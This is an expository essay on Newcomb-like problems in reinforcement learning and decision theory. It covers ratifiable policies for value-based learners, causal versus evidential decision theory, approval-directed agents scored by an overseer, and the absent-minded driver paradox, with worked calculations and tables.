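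With that kind of predictor, the answer depends on whose records one averages. Suppose half of a large group of agents have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1. In the pooled records, one-boxing earns 820,000 on average and two-boxing 181,000, although in each agent's own records two-boxing earns 1,000 more on average. One-boxing has the higher pooled average because most of it is done by agents with p = 0.9, for whom the box is usually full.

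### Policies that a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues extend the MDP by letting the next state and the reward depend on the agent's policy as well as on the state and action. They call a policy optimal if it has the highest expected discounted reward for a given distribution of starting states. This is the conventional criterion, but changing the policy now also changes how the environment behaves. By this criterion, always one-boxing is optimal in Newcomb's problem.

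Some familiar facts about optimal policies no longer hold. One-boxing is optimal but violates the Bellman optimality equation, because two-boxing has the higher value whatever the policy. In other problems, every optimal policy is random. In "Death in Damascus", a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to a city drawn separately from the traveller's policy. The traveller gets 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. A traveller who picks Damascus with probability p has an expected reward of 10 · 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 5 at p = 1/2 and is 0 if the traveller always picks the same city.

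The coin toss scores higher than both policies it mixes. In the section on reward functions, this was a sign that a criterion isn't an expected return. But that check assumes that the environment behaves the same way with or without the coin, and here the coin changes where Death goes.

Bell and colleagues prove that value-based learners, such as Q-learning agents, can converge only to ratifiable policies, which choose only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. The theorem assumes that the probability of taking an action with the highest estimated value approaches 1, and that the estimates approach the true values if the policy converges. A learner can't converge to a policy that keeps taking an inferior action, because its estimates would eventually reveal the difference and the learner would stop taking that action.

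When the predictor samples from the policy, always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem. A learner that explores forever therefore either fails to converge or ends up with 1,000 per round instead of 1,000,000. Its estimates are correct, since two-boxing earns 1,000 more than one-boxing under its current policy.

Learners that stop exploring can do better. Bell and colleagues show that such a learner can settle on a policy only if the actions it still takes have equal values, a condition that every deterministic policy meets. A learner can stay with one-boxing because it no longer tries two-boxing. But this weaker condition can still exclude the optimal policy. In one of their examples, action a always earns 1 more than action b, and both lose 100 times the squared distance between the probability of choosing a and one half. The best policy chooses a 50.5% of the time,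 but no value-based learner can settle there because a always has the higher value.

Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to future work, but REINFORCE has the same difficulty. When p rises, the average reward of the policy changes at the rate

−1,000 + 1,000,000 = 999,000

The first term is the difference in reward between the actions for a given prediction, and the second is the effect of p on the predictor. REINFORCE compares the rewards of different actions drawn from one policy, so it estimates only the first term, −1,000, and moves towards two-boxing. A method that ran each candidate policy for a while and compared their total rewards would estimate both terms.

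A problem can have several ratifiable policies, some much worse than others. Suppose two players with the same policy get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, with average rewards of 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively.

### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment changes continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally explores at random. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. The agent never does this, so it can't converge. It may spend half its time in each city, as an optimal traveller would, and still die almost every time, because at any moment it is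 nearly certain to pick one particular city and Death knows which.

Softmax agents give each action a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action task, the Repellor Problem, in which softmax agents that slowly become less random almost surely never converge. The only ratifiable policy is again an even mixture, but learning moves an agent with a nearby policy further away on average.

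In simulations, softmax agents did converge in many problems. One was a version of Death in Damascus in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. Its only ratifiable policy, going to Aleppo with probability 2/3, is also optimal. Over at least 20,000 runs per setting, agents that reduced their randomness slowly enough reliably converged to this policy.

They had less success with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent uses the agent's own policy, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five runs each, softmax and ε-greedy agents kept changing their favourite action, and the ε-greedy agents' cycles kept getting longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind converges. Failing to converge may be better here, because the only ratifiable policy plays all three actions equally often and averages (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3. Always playing rock would give 0, since every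 game would be a draw, and an agent that explores 1% of the time averages about −0.09 whichever action it favours.

A designer can sometimes remove the conflict by changing the reward. Fining the agent 2,000 for two-boxing makes two-boxing worse by 1,000 at every p, so one-boxing becomes the only ratifiable policy. But to choose the fine, the designer has to know that the environment responds to the policy.

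Bell and colleagues give the example of a trial in which self-driving cars choose at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style a car is using that day, so the trial would probably favour careful driving. If the cars always drove carefully and everyone knew it, other drivers might cut in front of them more often, which would lengthen journeys and cancel some of the safety benefit. The trial can't detect this effect because it varies the cars' actions but not the policy that other drivers know about.

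Another approach is to build learning agents that evaluate whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built one in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). The agent applies the robust (worst-case) criterion to a set of hypotheses, which can include hypotheses about how the environment responds to policies. It found the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem, but so far it handles only problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes.

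### Does a higher average show a better choice?

Philosophers who favour two-boxing don't dispute any of these averages. Most of them accept causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would bring about. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two theories as formulas. If s is the state of the opaque box and u(s, a) is the payoff of action a in that state, then

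evidential value of a = the sum over s of P(s | a) · u(s, a)

causal value of a = the sum over s of P(s) · u(s, a)

With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, P(full | one-boxing) is 0.99 and P(full | two-boxing) is 0.01, so the evidential value is 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. In the causal formula, the probability of a full box is the same for both actions, so two-boxing is worth 1,000 more whatever that probability is. An evidential agent one-boxes whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

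One-boxers ask two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?" If two-boxing is rational, it seems odd that two-boxers reliably end up with less money. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, develops a reply for causal decision theory that distinguishes between doing well because of one's opportunities and because of one's decisions. A typical one-boxer chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and takes the smaller amount, while a typical two-boxer chooses between nothing and $1,000 and takes the $1,000.

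Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which this reply is especially persuasive. A parasite makes people ill and also attracts them to cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and can't cause an infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. Suppose petting is worth 1, infection is worth −10, and 80% of people who pet the kitten are infected, compared with 20% of those who don't. Those who pet it then average −7 and the others −2. An evidential agent would therefore leave the kitten alone, although doing so doesn't prevent infection.

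Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by whether its agent ends up with the most utility. By that standard, causal agents fail in Newcomb's problem and evidential agents fail in the kitten problem, so they accept neither theory. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 31% favoured two-boxing and 21% one-boxing.

Some two-boxers say that the predictor rewards irrational people. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky answers that a being could reward people for having a certain gene, or for following a certain procedure when they think, regardless of what they choose. Newcomb's predictor is different because it pays anyone it expects to one-box, however they reach that decision. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still point out that the agent can no longer change what the predictor expected. Wells presents a new problem and argues that, in it, a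 "Why ain'cha rich?" argument succeeds against evidential decision theory.

Another defence of one-boxing is that the agent would have committed to it in advance. If the agent chooses a policy before the predictor examines it, the choice affects what goes into the box, so even a causal decision theorist would choose one-boxing. A designer who writes a program that the predictor will later read is in this position. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a case in which the predictor relied on the agent's DNA at birth. Any commitment the agent could make would then come too late to affect the prediction, and a causal decision theorist would still recommend two-boxing.

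The advance perspective also leaves open what an agent should do if it is already facing the boxes and never made a commitment. Causal decision theorists can say that the agent's only misfortune was being unable to bind itself earlier. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne used this defence of standard decision theory in another debate, arguing that it doesn't count against a rule if agents who follow it meet disaster only when they can't bind themselves. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) shows that this principle has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

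Someone choosing a policy before the environment reacts to it should compare the average rewards of whole policies, and both theories agree on this. They disagree about what to do after the prediction has been made, and the averages can't resolve that disagreement because both sides accept them.

### Contracts, tests and looking into the box

Everitt and colleagues extended the theories to agents that make several decisions in a row. They found one natural causal version and two evidential ones. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence about the hidden state of the world, while a policy-evidential agent also treats its planned later actions as evidence.

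| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-boxes | One-boxes | Two-boxes |
| With a contract on offer | Doesn't sign, one-boxes | Doesn't sign, one-boxes | Signs, one-boxes |
| With a chance to look first | Doesn't look, one-boxes | Doesn't look, one-boxes | Indifferent, two-boxes |
| Kitten | Doesn't pet it | Doesn't pet it | Pets it |
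| Kitten, with a doctor available | Sees the doctor, doesn't pet it | Skips the doctor, doesn't pet it | Sees the doctor, pets it |

The contract costs $300,000 and requires the agent to pay $2,000 if it two-boxes. A causal agent signs if the predictor hasn't made its prediction yet, because the contract will make one-boxing the better action and the predictor will foresee this. The causal agent ends up with about $700,000, while the evidential agents get the million without a contract.

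Evidential agents do worse in other ways. They refuse to look inside the opaque box, even for free, because once they saw what was in it, their action would no longer be evidence about its contents and they would take both boxes. In the last problem, a doctor can test for the parasite and remove it for a fee. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan not to pet any kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the test.

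The causal agent's choice also depends on how the modeller describes the problem. If the model has a hidden state for the contents of the box, the causal agent two-boxes. If the model instead treats the contents as random noise that follows the action, with the same probabilities, the action isn't evidence about anything hidden, and the causal agent acts like the action-evidential one. An ordinary MDP describes the accurate predictor in this second way. It specifies the average reward that follows each action, but not whether the action caused that reward. Everitt and colleagues say nobody has found a general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

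### When an overseer gives the score

An agent's reward may come from an overseer, a person or program that judges its actions. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that maximises this reward when it is the overseer's estimate of how much utility the action achieved. The agent and the overseer may each follow causal or evidential decision theory, and whose decision theory determines the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer can see.

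Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent received, the score depends only on the money, so the agent's own decision theory determines its choice. A causal agent two-boxes and an evidential agent one-boxes, whatever the overseer believes.

Now suppose nobody observes the money and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. Even a causal agent then one-boxes, because its action causes its score. A causal overseer always scores two-boxing 1,000 higher, so even an evidential agent two-boxes. Many real cases lie between these extremes.

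Causal decision theorists agree that an agent that has taken both boxes probably received only about $1,000. If a causal overseer who sees only the action gives that estimate as the score, the agent will learn to one-box. To make the agent two-box, the overseer has to give scores that differ from the best estimate of what the agent received.

### A driver who can't tell two junctions apart

An agent can face a similar problem without a predictor if it doesn't know how many times it has already made the same decision. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes an absent-minded driver on a motorway. Taking the first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), taking the second leads home (payoff 4), and continuing past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether they have already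 passed one. Like the robot that couldn't tell the yard from the hall, the driver has to use the same rule in both places.

If the driver continues with probability p at each junction, the expected payoff at the start of the journey is

4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. A driver who doesn't randomise can never get home and does best by always continuing, for a payoff of 1.

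Over 900 trips with p = 2/3, the expected results are as follows.

| Outcome | Trips | Payoff | Junctions reached per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first exit | 300 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves at the second exit | 200 | 4 | 2 |
| Reaches the motel | 400 | 1 | 2 |

The driver reaches the first junction 900 times and the second 600 times. So when the driver arrives at a junction, it seems reasonable to believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first.

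Suppose the driver now reconsiders the plan. If α is the probability of being at the first junction, continuing with probability p from now on has an expected payoff of

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

For α = 0.6, this is highest at p = 1/3. The driver expects 1.8 from switching to that rule and 1.6 from keeping to the plan. Yet the driver has learned nothing new, since they knew from the start that they would reach a junction. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox.

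A driver who reasons this way at every junction won't average 1.8 per trip. They would continue with probability 1/3 each time and average only 1. The calculation assumes a 40% chance that the driver has already passed the first exit, which is correct only if they continued there with probability 2/3. Switching would raise the expected payoff if the driver got a single unexpected opportunity to change the rule, at one junction picked at random from all 1,500 visits.

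### Weighting junctions or trips

One attempt to avoid the inconsistency is to look for a rule that the driver wouldn't want to change on arriving at a junction. A driver who continues with probability p reaches the second junction an average of p times for every visit to the first, so the probability of being at the first is α = 1/(1 + p). Substituting this into the condition for the best p gives p = 4/9. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), a survey of replies to their original paper, reports that this is the only rule the driver wouldn't want to change if they can change their behaviour at the current junction and any later one. But a driver who follows it averages only 1.19 per trip.

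Another attempt lets the belief change along with p and maximises the resulting expected payoff, (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). This gives p ≈ 0.53 and an average of 1.28 per trip. Commenters on *the absent minded driver*, an online post about the problem, point out that the formula counts a trip twice if it includes both junctions, although the trip pays only once. In the table, the 900 trips earn 1,200 in total, an average of 1.33. Counting the payoff once for each junction reached gives 2,400 over 1,500 visits, an average of 1.6, which would be right if the driver settled a separate bet at each junction.

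Reasoning at the junction can agree with the plan in at least two ways. In one, the driver keeps the belief of 0.6 but assumes that they control only the current action. The other junction stays at p = 2/3. The expected payoffs are

leave now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

continue now: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

Exiting and continuing have equal expected payoffs, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. *The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) defends this approach and concludes that there is no paradox. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes it as causal decision theory with "generalised thirding", a rule that weights each junction by how often the driver reaches it.

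For any p, leaving is worth 4p/(1 + p) and continuing is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p), which are also the average payoffs that a value-based learner would record for the two actions. The two values are equal only at p = 2/3, so the only ratifiable policy here is the optimal one, unlike in Newcomb's problem.

Agreement is also possible if the driver treats the decision as setting the rule for both junctions, as an evidential decision theorist would. The driver then has to give each whole trip its original probability and divide that probability between the junctions on the trip, a rule Tewolde and colleagues call generalised double halving. The expected payoff at the junction is again 4p − 3p², because each trip's total probability is unchanged.

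With p = 2/3, this second rule gives a probability of 2/3 to being at the first junction. But changing α alone isn't enough. One commenter on the post put the corresponding belief, α = 1 − p/2, into the replanning formula and got p ≈ 0.58. The formula assumes that a driver who knows they are at the first junction still has a 1 − p chance of leaving there. But trips that end at the first exit keep their full weight at that junction, while longer trips are split between the two junctions, so for p = 2/3 the chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

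| Reasoning at the junction | Chance of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the original plan | 2/3 | **1.33** |
| Replan from the original belief of 0.6 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| Find a rule that replanning leaves unchanged | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Maximise the average over junction visits | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Control one junction, weight by visits | 2/3 | **1.33** |
| Control both junctions, weight whole trips | 2/3 | **1.33** |

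Piccione and Rubinstein aren't convinced that any single approach is correct. Aumann and colleagues object that a driver can't control what happens at a junction they are not at. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it is just as mysterious to treat a change of mind as a single event that is no evidence of what the driver will do in identical circumstances. This is essentially the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

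A bad plan can also pass a check of the current action. A participant in the online discussion *cdt edt udt* gives such an example. Suppose the driver gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 4 for reaching the motel. The best plan is to continue past both exits. But a driver who plans to leave at every exit knows that they are at the first one, and that if they continued they would leave at the second and get 0. So they leave at the first and get 1.

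Tewolde and colleagues prove that the best plan always passes the causal test, and that a plan passes exactly when it satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. Gradient methods can search for plans that pass, but may not find the best one, which is NP-hard to find in general. If the driver can't randomise, no plan passes the causal test in the original problem, even though always continuing is then the best plan.

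### The predictor's simulation as another junction

Cooper and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to make a causal agent one-box. Suppose the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxes. The agent can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation, just as the driver can't tell which junction they are at. If it gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, one-boxing is worth

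0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

more than two-boxing, because in the simulation its action causes the predictor to fill the box. A probability of just over 1 in 1,001 of being the simulation would be enough.

This also explains why the value-based learners, which record only their real choices, fail when the predictor samples from their policy. A learner that also recorded the sampled choice, and credited it with the money from that round, would value one-boxing 499,500 higher on average than two-boxing at every p.

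People can disagree about the probability of being in a simulation. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent, and on heads it fills the box at random, so it is right 75% of the time. The agent makes one decision if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Someone who gives heads and tails equal probability puts the chance of being the simulation at 1/4, while someone who counts decisions puts it at 1/3. A causal agent one-boxes in either case.

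Cooper and colleagues generalise this to predictors that don't run simulations. If the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, the agent can be given beliefs under which the policy that is best in advance is also acceptable to a causal agent, though worse policies may be acceptable too. If the predictor's behaviour can jump abruptly, then in some problems no reasonable theory of such beliefs makes the best policy acceptable. The approach also requires the agent to take seriously that it might be part of a prediction, even when the predictor isn't running a copy of it. A causal agent that rejects this idea will still take both boxes.
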